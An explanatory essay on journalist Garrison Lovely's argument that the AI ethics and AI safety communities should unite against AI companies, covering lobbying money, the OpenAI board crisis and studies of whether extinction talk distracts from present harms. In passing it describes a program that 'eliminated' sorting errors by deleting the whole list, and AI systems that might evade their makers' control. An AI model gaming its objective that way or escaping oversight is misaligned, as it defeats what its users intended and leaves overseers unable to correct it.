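# Garrison Lovely on bridging the AI ethics and AI safety communities

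## Who is Garrison Lovely, and what divides AI ethics from AI safety?

Garrison Lovely is an American freelance journalist who covers artificial intelligence from the political left. His central argument is that the AI ethics and AI safety communities, which have quarrelled for years, should work together to oppose the AI companies they both want to restrain. Researchers and advocates in AI ethics focus on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation at work. The AI safety community focuses on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Lovely holds that both kinds of harm come from powerful companies racing each other with little accountability.

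He first made the case at length in January 2024 in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of the winter issue of Jacobin, an American socialist magazine. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, a summary posted on the online forum LessWrong, he said the story took five months and three dozen interviews and written exchanges. *Garrison Lovely* (2023), his contributor page at the left-wing magazine The Nation, lists a 2023 feature on the consulting firm McKinsey, a 2024 article on the AI industry's resistance to a California safety bill, and "Freeze AI!", a September 2026 essay on the lessons of the movement against nuclear weapons. He also writes a newsletter called Obsolete. His book of the same name, subtitled *The AI Industry's Trillion-Dollar Race to Replace Us—and How to Stop It*, came out in September 2026 from OR Books and Nation Books. In *"Sam Altman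 Would Hate It"*, the newsletter post announcing the book, Lovely (2026) said that it drew on hundreds of conversations and that he wrote it for both AI insiders and "skeptics and lefties".

Lovely has ties to the AI safety side through effective altruism, and he disclosed them in Jacobin. Effective altruism is a movement, and a strand of moral philosophy, devoted to doing as much good as possible with the resources one has. Its members were among the first to take seriously the existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently strips humanity of control over its future. Lovely came across the movement in 2017. He began giving 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities working on global health and against factory farming, organised a local group as a volunteer, and worked for a nonprofit on global poverty. He says he viewed the movement's AI people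 "with some wariness" because so much avoidable suffering was already happening. He also received a one-time grant from EA Funds, a grant-maker in the movement, for publishing work at New York Focus, a newsroom that covers New York politics. The grant was unrelated to AI, but EA Funds takes money from Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI safety organisations, including many that appear in his article. Readers may want to remember these ties when he judges which community has behaved worse.

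### Three camps

AI ethics researchers study how automated systems treat the people subject to them. Lovely's examples include the 2018 paper "Gender Shades," on algorithmic bias, by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The researchers he interviewed expected AI to bring more of the harms they were already documenting: racial discrimination in jailing and lending decisions, workplaces run like Amazon warehouses, attacks on the working poor, and a richer and more entrenched technical elite. They did not expect it to cause extinction or end all employment. These researchers want companies to answer for what their models do, open their algorithms to inspection, and test for unfairness and correct it.

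AI safety starts from the problem that no one can yet reliably make an AI system pursue complex human values. Engineers train modern systems on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Safety researchers worry about what happens when companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds humans at almost any intellectual task. Such a system could do AI research, including on its own successors, and so might soon become far more capable than the people in charge of it. It could harm people without hating them if they were an obstacle to its goal. Many in the community also fear that weaker systems could help someone make a biological weapon. Their proposals range from research on control, to regulating the most advanced models, to slowing development or stopping it by treaty.

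A third camp worries that AI is coming too slowly. Its most prominent member in Lovely's reporting is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who agrees with the safety community that AGI is possible but expects it to bring an age of abundance. This camp sees regulation as the danger. Andreessen has written that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". The camp's online wing calls itself effective accelerationism, a name that mocks effective altruism.

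The book calls these camps worriers, who fear AGI; critics, who doubt that it is possible or near; and accelerationists, who want it quickly. These labels do not quite match the older ones. Lovely defined AI ethics in 2024 by the harms its members work on, whereas the book defines critics by what they believe about the technology. Someone who works on biased lending software and expects AGI within five years belongs to AI ethics but is not a critic in the book's sense. That person is very close to the position Lovely calls AI reform, whose supporters take the technology's power seriously and look more to governance than to technical fixes.

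Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace much of the disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety people to how likely they think it is that someone will build autonomous agents humans cannot control. Safety people think this will eventually happen if the technology keeps developing, while ethics people put the chance of it happening in the foreseeable future close to zero. Many of their other disputes follow from this one, including how urgent the problem is, how to divide funding, which regulations are proportionate, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. People who think the risk is negligible may come to see those who constantly talk about it as foolish or trying to sell something.

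Evidence about AI's capabilities could in principle narrow that gap, but it would do less to narrow the second difference Bristow and colleagues describe, which is moral. Safety researchers lean utilitarian and consider the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers prioritize the people who now carry the heaviest burdens. Two researchers could therefore agree on every forecast and still spend a grant differently.

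### How the quarrel turned bitter

The two communities could disagree about all of this without being rude, but much of the bitterness has to do with how particular people treated one another. The case most often cited is Gebru's.

Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until late 2020, when the company forced her out after a dispute over a draft paper. The now-famous "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued that large language models damage the environment, amplify social biases and string words together without understanding them. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, but Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who then worked at Google, did not. Hinton resigned in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger that AI might wipe out humanity. Lovely recounts in Jacobin that when CNN asked Hinton why he had not backed an earlier whistleblower, he answered that Gebru's concerns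 were different from his own and "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

Hinton's point is understandable, since extinction, if it is a live possibility, is worse than biased software. But Bristow and colleagues note that safety people use "existential" for risks to the whole species, while ethics people also use it for risks to the existence of particular persons and communities. To ethics people, Hinton seemed to be ranking some people's lives below a hypothetical risk. He was also explaining why he had kept quiet while a colleague lost her job, and a ranking of risks does not really explain his silence.

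Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had conceded something similar the year before. In an August 2022 Twitter thread, excerpted in *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)*, he wrote that it was so hard to bring the AI world together because some people working on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms, which he called very alienating. Clark did not say how many people did this, so his remark cannot show that the habit was general, but he knew the long-term policy world from the inside and had no obvious reason to invent the complaint. He also gave a less flattering explanation for the attention that bias receives, writing that people can measure and audit it, whereas nobody has a clue what to do about many of the long-term problems.

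Lovely wrote that safety people rarely attack AI ethics in public and that the reverse is not true, though he granted that safety's advocates have sometimes been "hard to stomach". His claim about who attacks whom rests on his impression as a reporter. Bristow and colleagues collected grievances on both sides. Safety people have dismissed ethics concerns as pet issues or as squabbles over status, and some have gloated over their own press coverage. Ethics people have called fear of extinction a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and some have traced the whole safety agenda to eugenics. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect the individuals involved, so outsiders cannot check several of the complaints. Their list also does not show how common any of this behaviour was.

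He also had a good explanation for the timing. In the late 2010s the public was listening to AI ethics researchers. Books such as Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) won wide praise, while the safety community had wealthy supporters in the San Francisco Bay Area but seemed odd to people almost everywhere else. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within a year hundreds of researchers had signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and two podcast hosts had asked the head of the US Federal Trade Commission for her estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Ethics researchers had spent years carefully studying real cases, often against their employers' wishes, and now saw the attention go to people warning of a catastrophe that had not happened. When the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, called in March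 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, more than 30,000 people signed. Some of the angriest replies came from researchers who also thought the industry was out of control.

### Who has the money?

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist known for research on flawed and discriminatory AI, gave Lovely a simpler reason for the animosity: "one side has just way more money and power than the other side." She said this advantage lets that side push its agenda more directly.

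Lovely cited an estimate that AI safety start-ups and nonprofits received $144 million in 2022, four times the 2020 amount. He could not find an equivalent figure for AI ethics, so his numbers neither confirm nor refute Raji's claim. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety people dispute the imbalance. Lovely argued that industry dwarfs both communities, citing a report by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in American politics, that US spending on AI lobbying was roughly $94 million in the first quarter of 2023.

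That second figure almost certainly isn't the amount spent on lobbying about AI. Organisations that lobby the US government disclose their total spending for the quarter and the subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, therefore reported that nobody knows the exact amount spent on AI. According to Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* (2023), nearly 140 filers mentioned AI in that same quarter. They included four of the country's ten biggest lobbying spenders, among them the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Medical Association, which also lobby on many other issues. OpenSecrets' total of $957 million for the whole of 2023 covered lobbying on all issues by groups that had lobbied on AI, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington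 DC*. The $94 million looks like the same kind of total for a single quarter, when fewer groups were lobbying on AI.

A later count also casts doubt on the idea that $94 million went to lobbying on AI alone in the first quarter of the boom. Bloomberg Government put Washington lobbying firms' revenue from AI work at nearly $300 million for the whole period since the start of 2023. That total excludes companies' in-house lobbyists, so the comparison is not conclusive.

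The $94 million is therefore best read as a ceiling, and the true figure may have been much lower. If a tenth of the money concerned AI, the total would be about $38 million over a year, well below what safety groups received in 2022, and Lovely's comparison would be reversed. The comparison was loose anyway, since most safety organisations are not lobbyists. His conclusion still holds because he had better evidence for it. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, and the budget of either community is tiny by comparison.

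### Are there really two sides?

By 2026 the camps had become harder to place politically. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), an article on Lovely's book, repeats his examples of unlikely allies. Elon Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen, and Steve Bannon has agreed with Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, adds that Bannon and Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen also discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Raji's complaint about who can afford to push an agenda still applies. Critics also remain suspicious of the industry's motives. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*,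 accuses technology's "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

Bristow and colleagues think it is a mistake to divide people into two camps, and they describe the stereotypes only to criticize them. The ethics and safety communities overlap, members of each disagree with one another, and many people fit neither, including open-source developers, security professionals, regulators, and most people outside rich countries. People differ on whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether concentrated corporate power is undemocratic, and their answer to one question does not reliably predict their answers to the others. The usual vocabulary makes things worse, because reserving the word "safety" for extinction implies that a man arrested over a faulty face match was never unsafe.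 Adding a third camp does not solve the problem either. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also describes three, but the fears it lists include a world dominated by China, which is not the focus of any of Lovely's camps.

At first, this seems to count against Lovely less than one might expect, because Bristow and colleagues also want to bridge the two communities. The common ground they find is close to his. Both communities worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and both believe that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously. Lovely also reported on people with ties to both sides, such as Sam Bowman, an AI professor who has worked on algorithmic bias and signed the statement on extinction.

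The objection has more force against the division Lovely proposes instead. In his summary of the cover story, he wrote that the shouting match hides a more important division between people who want AI to earn more money and people who want it to serve human values. Some of his own sources fall on both sides of this new binary. Clark helped found a company that competes at the frontier of AI, but he also wrote that AI which needs so much capital is anti-democratic, in the same thread in which he criticised the long-term policy world.

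## Why does he think present harms and extinction risk have the same cause?

The line Lovely draws between people who want AI to earn money and people who want it to serve human values depends on his claim that present harms and extinction risk have the same cause. He makes the argument over the length of a magazine story and a book, but its steps are roughly these:

1. AI companies compete with one another for profit and market share.
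2. A company in that position gains by releasing products early, spending less on safety, and leaving other people to bear the costs.
3. This pressure produces harmful products now, and will produce systems nobody can control if the companies succeed in building AGI.
4. Restraining the companies would therefore reduce both kinds of harm, so AI ethics and AI safety people have a reason to work together.

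Reporters can check how companies behave today. The claim that the same behaviour would end in loss of control is a prediction, and whether the two communities should therefore cooperate is a separate political question.

### The evidence from 2024

Lovely's clearest example of a company cutting corners is Google's release of Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. According to his 2024 Jacobin story, Google declared a "code red", adjusted how much risk it would accept, and rushed the chatbot out despite objections from its own staff, some of whom called it "a pathological liar". This is good evidence that a rival's success can make a company less careful, but weaker evidence that a company would risk catastrophe, because it might take chances with an unreliable chatbot that it would not take with a system it believed could kill everyone.

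Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, doubts that companies would make that distinction. Lovely quotes him as saying that cutting corners on safety largely drives AI development, and that he does not think intentions particularly matter under intense competition. Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. An AI researcher at Google told Lovely that big corporations rushing for market share see safety as a silly distraction. These are opinions, and the Google researcher is anonymous, but both people know the industry.

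Lovely also looked at how the companies treated people whose job was to raise concerns about AI. Many large technology companies gutted their AI ethics teams, and some retaliated against whistleblowers. Google DeepMind's ethics board, whose members included the existential risk researcher Toby Ord, met in 2015 and never again. Google, at least, seems to have put building the technology ahead of both concerns, rather than cutting ethics work to spend more on preventing catastrophe, which would have made the two communities rivals for the same money.

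Lovely argues that laboratories founded to do good behave this way because they needed capital. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all began as independent organisations. By the end of 2023, Google owned DeepMind, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI in return for 49 percent of its for-profit arm, and Anthropic had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon. DeepMind's founders, worried about what Google would do with their inventions, tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their pay and stock awards.

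A developer at a leading lab told Lovely that the people who run the labs mostly expect AI to make money unnecessary, and seek profit in order to raise funds. The investors who supply those funds then press for profit in earnest. By this account, Lovely's argument does not require AI company leaders to be greedy.

OpenAI's founders had given a nonprofit board control of the business and a duty to humanity instead of to investors. Sam Altman said in 2021 that they had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit". On November 17, 2023, the board fired him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and every OpenAI employee, and the vast majority of employees threatened to accept. In less than a week he was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at $86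 billion.

Lovely reports that OpenAI's board fired Altman mainly because it no longer trusted him, not because of an immediate safety concern, so the episode is not a clear case of profit defeating safety. It still supports Lovely's argument, because a board with a duty to humanity could not keep Altman out when the company's main investor and staff opposed the decision. A board that cannot dismiss a chief executive it distrusts probably could not stop him from training a dangerous model either.

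Lovely then compares corporations with the machines that safety researchers fear. Those researchers worry about "misaligned optimizers", systems that pursue a goal so ruthlessly that they sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. In one real example he gives, a program meant to eliminate sorting errors in a list deleted the whole list. The AI Objectives Institute, a research lab that wants to connect AI ethics and AI safety, sees capitalism as an optimizer of this kind, and Lovely notes that the pursuit of profit also leads to monopolies and poisoned rivers. The magazine story ends with the line "it's capitalism versus humanity." In *My Cover Story in Jacobin* (2024), a summary for his newsletter's readers, he mentions left-wing friends who call capitalism "the real misaligned superintelligence".

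This comparison is a good way to explain extinction risk to socialists, but it does not show that the two problems have a common cause, because things can behave alike for different reasons. Corporations also consist of people, who can leak documents, strike or resign, and courts can break a corporation up. A superintelligent machine might have no such limits, which is why safety researchers fear it more than they fear an oil company.

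Lovely needs a causal link as well as a resemblance, and he takes one from Markus Anderljung, the policy chief at GovAI, an AI safety think tank. Anderljung wrote to him that anyone worried about capitalism today should worry even more about an economy run largely by AI systems that companies have trained to maximize profit. In that economy, the profit motive would shape the AI systems' own goals.

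### What the book adds

In the book, Lovely calls the industry's goal the Obsoleting Project, the attempt to build machines that can replace all human labour. He asks readers to think of AGI as a new type of machine, one that produces labour itself, rather than as a new type of brain. Owners have always been able to replace some workers with equipment, as they did when tractors replaced scythes, but they still needed people, who take years to raise and educate. A machine that could do any job would remove that limit. Lovely cites OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work".

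The idea ties the two kinds of harm together more closely than the 2024 story did, because the same investment can lead to either one. A machine that works as intended lets its owners do without workers, who then lose most of their bargaining power. If it does not work as intended, people may lose control of a system built to surpass them.

Christopher Webb, who reviewed the book for Jacobin, describes what the beginning of obsolescence feels like. His friend is a software engineer at a company that has adopted an "AI-first approach". Whenever a problem stumps the team, someone asks the friend why he doesn't just give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which produces an impressive solution within minutes. The friend doesn't mind having the solution, but it bothers him that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority. His complaint doesn't fit easily under either discrimination or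 catastrophe, but Lovely's framework can include it, which helps Lovely's case. Webb points out, though, that Lovely treats obsolescence as a problem of political economy and doesn't show how workers experience it.

Lovely calls his own position AI reform. Webb quotes him as saying that reformers see present harms and potential catastrophes as "symptoms of the same underlying dynamics", namely competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. In *"Sam Altman Would Hate It"*, he calls deep learning, the method behind modern AI, "incredible", but says that the wrong people are applying it to the wrong things.

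Unaccountable, concentrated power is a broader diagnosis than "capitalism versus humanity", and a better one, because a government ministry can also hold such power. But this diagnosis explains less. Powerful institutions that nobody holds to account cause many of the world's problems, and we do not usually conclude that everyone working on any of those problems should form an alliance.

#### The Alignment Polycrisis

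AI safety researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system's goals match what people want. Lovely thinks the usual discussion leaves out much of the difficulty, and he proposes that the problem has four layers, which he calls the Alignment Polycrisis.

The technical layer is getting machines to do what you want, and the normative layer is wanting the right things. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, told Lovely in 2023 that the normative layer raises all the questions of political philosophy again, and that he was not sure he trusted technology companies to answer them. The economic layer is the expectation that unregulated companies will do as much alignment as helps them compete. The geopolitical layer is fear of foreign adversaries, which drives a race that would not otherwise exist and which Lovely says people often invoke cynically. Altman used this reasoning in May 2023, when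 he told a Senate committee that he wanted America to lead and that one peril of slowing down was that China or somebody else would make faster progress.

Competition rewards companies for some alignment work, because customers want a model that follows instructions and does not insult them. It gives much less reward for safety work that customers cannot see, such as spending three months checking whether a model would behave differently if it had more power. A company could therefore make its products steadily more obedient and still neglect the rare failures that frighten safety researchers most.

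Lovely therefore concludes that solving the alignment problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving the problems of the Obsoleting Project. It would not be sufficient because an AGI that does exactly what it is told can still be used for harm. A company could tell it to replace the workforce, and a government with a similar machine could tell it to design weapons.

The claim that a solution is not necessary holds only as long as nobody builds AGI, which is what Lovely wants. If one developer built it anyway, everyone's safety would depend on technical alignment. Someone who shares Lovely's politics but doubts that a halt would last should still want other people to work on the technical problem.

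### Chatbots, suicide and AGI

Webb reports that Lovely illustrates AI reform with chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and with the possibility that AGI would pose a serious security risk. These cases are a good test of whether present harms and extinction risk have the same cause, because they seem to have little in common.

A company that sells a chatbot does better when people use it more, so it has a reason to make the chatbot warm, agreeable and available at any hour. It has much less reason to delay a release to test how the chatbot responds to a suicidal fifteen-year-old over several weeks, particularly if a competitor is about to release its own. If something goes wrong, the child and the family suffer the harm.

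Now suppose the same company and its competitor are both close to building AGI. Protecting the system from thieves and checking whether it would evade its makers' control might take six months, which the competitor could use to get ahead. If the company skips the work, most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. In both cases the company saves time and outsiders bear the consequences, as we would expect from Lovely's argument.

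However, the incentives are not quite the same. The people who run a chatbot company do not suffer when their product harms a child, unless a court makes them pay. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm that falls on people outside the transaction. The people who run an AGI company might die along with everyone else if they lost control of it, so they have a strong reason to be careful. They may race anyway because each believes a more reckless competitor will win if they stop. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down but nobody gains by slowing down alone.

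Lovely blames "competitive pressure" for both chatbot harms and extinction risk, which makes the two problems look more alike than they are. One country can do a lot about harmful chatbots by making companies liable for them. Liability does much less about extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and one company stopping alone might not reduce the risk. Teenagers have already died, while the AGI case is still a forecast, so someone who doubts that AGI is coming can accept everything Lovely says about chatbots and reject the rest.

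### Would a government or a nonprofit be safer?

Removing the pursuit of profit would probably remove only some of the danger, which suggests that profit is not the only cause. A laboratory with no investors or rivals could spend years on testing. But it would still face the technical problem, because government scientists know no better than private ones how to make an AI system reliably pursue complex human values.

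Lovely's own reporting also shows that people pursue AGI for reasons other than money. OpenAI was working toward it as a nonprofit years before it created a for-profit arm in 2019. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who now warns that AGI could kill everyone, published a manifesto at seventeen demanding a digital superintelligence because he was fed up with dictatorships, hunger and death. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks humanity should not resist being succeeded by machines. Lovely acknowledges in passing that some people pursue superintelligence simply for the glory of creating it.

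Governments also race one another. According to the 2024 story, the United States, China and Israel were developing lethal autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed new international law on them. A state laboratory that feared a foreign rival would be tempted to skip tests, much as Google was with Bard. OpenAI's history partly supports Lovely's emphasis on capitalism, because its nonprofit board lost control once the company depended on Microsoft's billions. But races of any kind make developers reckless, and capitalism is only one way of starting them. The geopolitical layer of the Polycrisis accounts for races between governments, which the slogan about capitalism and humanity left out.

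### Does one cause call for one remedy?

Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease. Fewer smokers would mean less of each, but oncologists and cardiologists still offer different treatments and may compete for the same hospital budget. AI could be similar. Both communities would benefit if governments could remove competitive pressure and concentrated power altogether, but most laws do something narrower.

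Two of Lovely's interviewees disagreed about this kind of law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results, but only for models larger than any company had likely trained by then. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Anderljung told Lovely that he too would like some regulation of the most capable and widely used existing models, but thought rules for future systems would be much easier to pass. Neither was defending the companies, but if lawmakers will pass only one rule, a rule for future models meets the demands of safety researchers and not yet those of ethics researchers.

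People can also want the same remedy without agreeing about the cause. In *conflicted on ai politics*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, a programmer who would like AI to go slower is "quite torn" about some allies who would push policy in the same direction, but who object that AI threatens art and automates work. The programmer thinks automation has been good overall and expects people to spend more time on art as it becomes easier to make. Lovely's theory of a common cause would not persuade the programmer, who does not regard some of the present harms as harms.

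### Is a shared opponent enough?

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a newsletter article by a member of the AI safety community, makes a more modest case for cooperation, leaving aside whether present harms and extinction risk have the same cause. It argues that both communities want some regulation and that the technology industry is spending heavily to prevent it. The article counts thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta alone. It also cites a finding by the Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations.

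Most of the objections to Lovely's case would not defeat a case like this. It does not depend on whether a government laboratory would be just as dangerous, or on whether AGI is possible. Transformer also points out that both communities supported the European Union's AI Act and Biden's executive order, so Myers West's complaint about thresholds did not keep them from backing the same measures.

A more recent example comes from the journalist Brian Merchant. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that almost everyone at the leading labs believes there is a decent chance their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) rejected the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thought it might help fuel the movement against big technology companies.

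An opponent can split an alliance like this by giving one side what it wants. For example, the companies could accept strict tests for whether their models could help build biological weapons if lawmakers dropped a bill on workplace surveillance. Safety groups that shared only an opponent with the ethics community might take the deal. Safety groups that accepted Lovely's view that both kinds of harm have the same cause would have a reason to refuse, because the deal would leave the companies as powerful and unaccountable as before, and he would expect them to go on causing both. This is the best reason for him to defend the stronger claim, even though the weaker one is easier to prove.

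An objection to both claims is that Lovely cannot tell ethics researchers that it makes no difference whether the extinction risk is real. If that risk is negligible, as many of them believe, AI companies would still do some harm, but so do carmakers and drug companies. We usually want less of an industry only when its harms outweigh its benefits. Even a small chance of extinction might outweigh almost any benefit, whereas biased lending software may only call for better software.

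Lovely has a good reply when it comes to ordinary regulation. People can support crash tests and recalls without being against cars, and they can support audits and liability for AI companies without being against AI. But the reply doesn't justify halting AGI development, which would mean giving up far more if the technology turned out to be safe and useful. To justify a halt, he has to rely on the Obsoleting Project. He argues that even an AGI that never endangered anyone's life would leave most people without work or bargaining power. This argument depends on companies being able to build such a machine, and the critics he most needs to persuade doubt that they can.

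## How does he answer critics who call extinction risk a distraction?

Many critics who doubt that companies can build AGI also think that talk of extinction does damage in the meantime. Their argument combines three claims: fear of extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from AI's present harms; companies spread the fear because it helps them; and the fear rests on an exaggerated view of what AI can do. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, companies could exploit a real danger, and people could fear an imaginary one without worrying any less about biased software.

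### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

*Big bang, low bar*, an article on how public institutions assess extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The same article objects that rich countries can work to prevent future suffering while ignoring people elsewhere who are already suffering.

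The distraction claim is most plausible when it concerns scarce resources, such as legislative time or foundation money. A bill on discrimination can be delayed by other bills even if nobody cares less about discrimination.

Lovely argues in his 2024 Jacobin story that concern about extinction is compatible with concern about AI's present harms. Many of his interviewees who fear extinction pointed out that AI can cause harm now and end the world later. He reports that safety advocates often compare their work to climate activism, and ask whether trying to prevent long-term warming dangerously distracts from air pollution and oil spills.

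The first part of this reply is true, but it doesn't answer the critics, who are complaining about priorities, not a contradiction. The climate comparison is better because it does concern priorities. But it works largely because burning less coal reduces both warming and air pollution, so people worried about either can support the same measure. Whether AI is similar depends on whether its present harms and extinction risk have a common cause. Lovely himself notes that scientists took nearly a century to agree about climate change and are still far from agreeing that we could permanently lose control to machines. He grants that there are "trade-offs that require careful consideration", but he doesn't say how to make them.

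Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

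Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep tone and politics consistent across the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

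Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm. Ratings of its capacity for immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first study. They rose by less in the third, and that increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Participants also consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

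One result in the second study points the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It disappeared in the third study. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so we should expect an occasional result like this by chance. The third study is also stronger evidence because it was larger and asked each participant about every outcome instead of one from each category.

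This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people indifferent to discrimination. It is much weaker evidence about legislatures and foundations. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a senator who spends an afternoon on bioweapons cannot spend it on hiring software. Reading five headlines is also not much like following the news for several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

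Government actions don't settle the matter either. All 28 countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 signed a declaration that recognized both existing harms and possible problems of control, but signing it required very little of them. The size threshold in Biden's executive order is a better example for critics, because it left out the systems people were already using. Still, critics would have to show that the government would have regulated existing models if nobody had mentioned extinction. Markus Anderljung thinks rules for future systems are much easier to pass, which suggests that the government might not have.

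A better test would be whether foundations cut their grants for work on discrimination when they began to fund AI safety, or whether the new money came from donors who would never have paid for that work. Lovely's figures are not enough to settle this, but they suggest that the two communities are not each other's main competitors for people. A September 2022 estimate found only 400 full-time AI safety researchers, and fewer than 900 people attended the main AI ethics conference in 2023, whereas a single AI conference in 2021 drew nearly 30,000 researchers. Either community could grow a great deal by recruiting from those 30,000 without taking anyone from the other.

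### Do companies spread the fear on purpose?

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute thinks the fear of extinction serves AI companies. Jacobin quotes her calling talk of existential risk "a play to take all the air out of the room", so that nothing meaningful happens in the present. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the prospect of AI destroying humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

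Critics suspect the companies of two motives for warning about extinction. One is marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and that attracts investors and customers. The other is avoiding regulation. Companies might prefer that lawmakers worry about future machines instead of the products on sale, or write rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow. That would be regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. The two motives don't fit together easily, because a company that tells lawmakers its product could kill everyone also gives them a strong reason to ban it.

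Ajeya Cotra, then an AI risk researcher at Open Philanthropy, told Lovely with some exasperation that concern about extinction was "a very anti-industry belief to have". She wrote that if companies are building things that will kill us all, the law should restrict them very stringently. Anderljung thought it natural to fear regulatory capture, but said the policies he preferred might well hurt the industry's biggest players.

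Cotra is right about what the belief implies, but the belief has also worked as marketing for the industry, whether or not anyone planned it. In February 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, despite his warnings about AGI, had done "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get crucial early funding from the investor Peter Thiel, and with a "critical" role in the decision to start OpenAI. Many young people in technology read Yudkowsky's blog and came away more convinced that AGI would be important than that it would be hard to survive.

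Lovely's main evidence against a deliberate campaign is who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. Nearly 700 people signed, most of them academics. Only one, Dustin Moskovitz, ran a publicly traded company, the productivity software firm Asana. He also finances Open Philanthropy. No Meta executives signed, nor did anyone from Amazon, Apple, IBM or the leading makers of AI hardware. Lovely asks why the heads of the big technology companies didn't sign if they wanted to amplify the story.

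It's a fair question, but the count doesn't settle it, because Altman and the heads of other top labs did sign. Amazon's absence is little evidence of OpenAI's motives. The labs that signed are the ones critics accuse of selling fear, and they had the most to gain from a reputation for building something tremendously powerful. They also weren't separate from the big technology companies, which owned or financed them.

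The count does show that academics took the fear seriously and that the industry was divided over it. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta, said in a debate on extinction, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it". According to Lovely, LeCun and Andrew Ng, a founder of the research group Google Brain, claimed to agree with Myers West about the companies' motives. Accelerationists also make the distraction argument, as the Jacobin review of Lovely's book points out. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto named both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies of progress, so he didn't regard fear of extinction as good for business.

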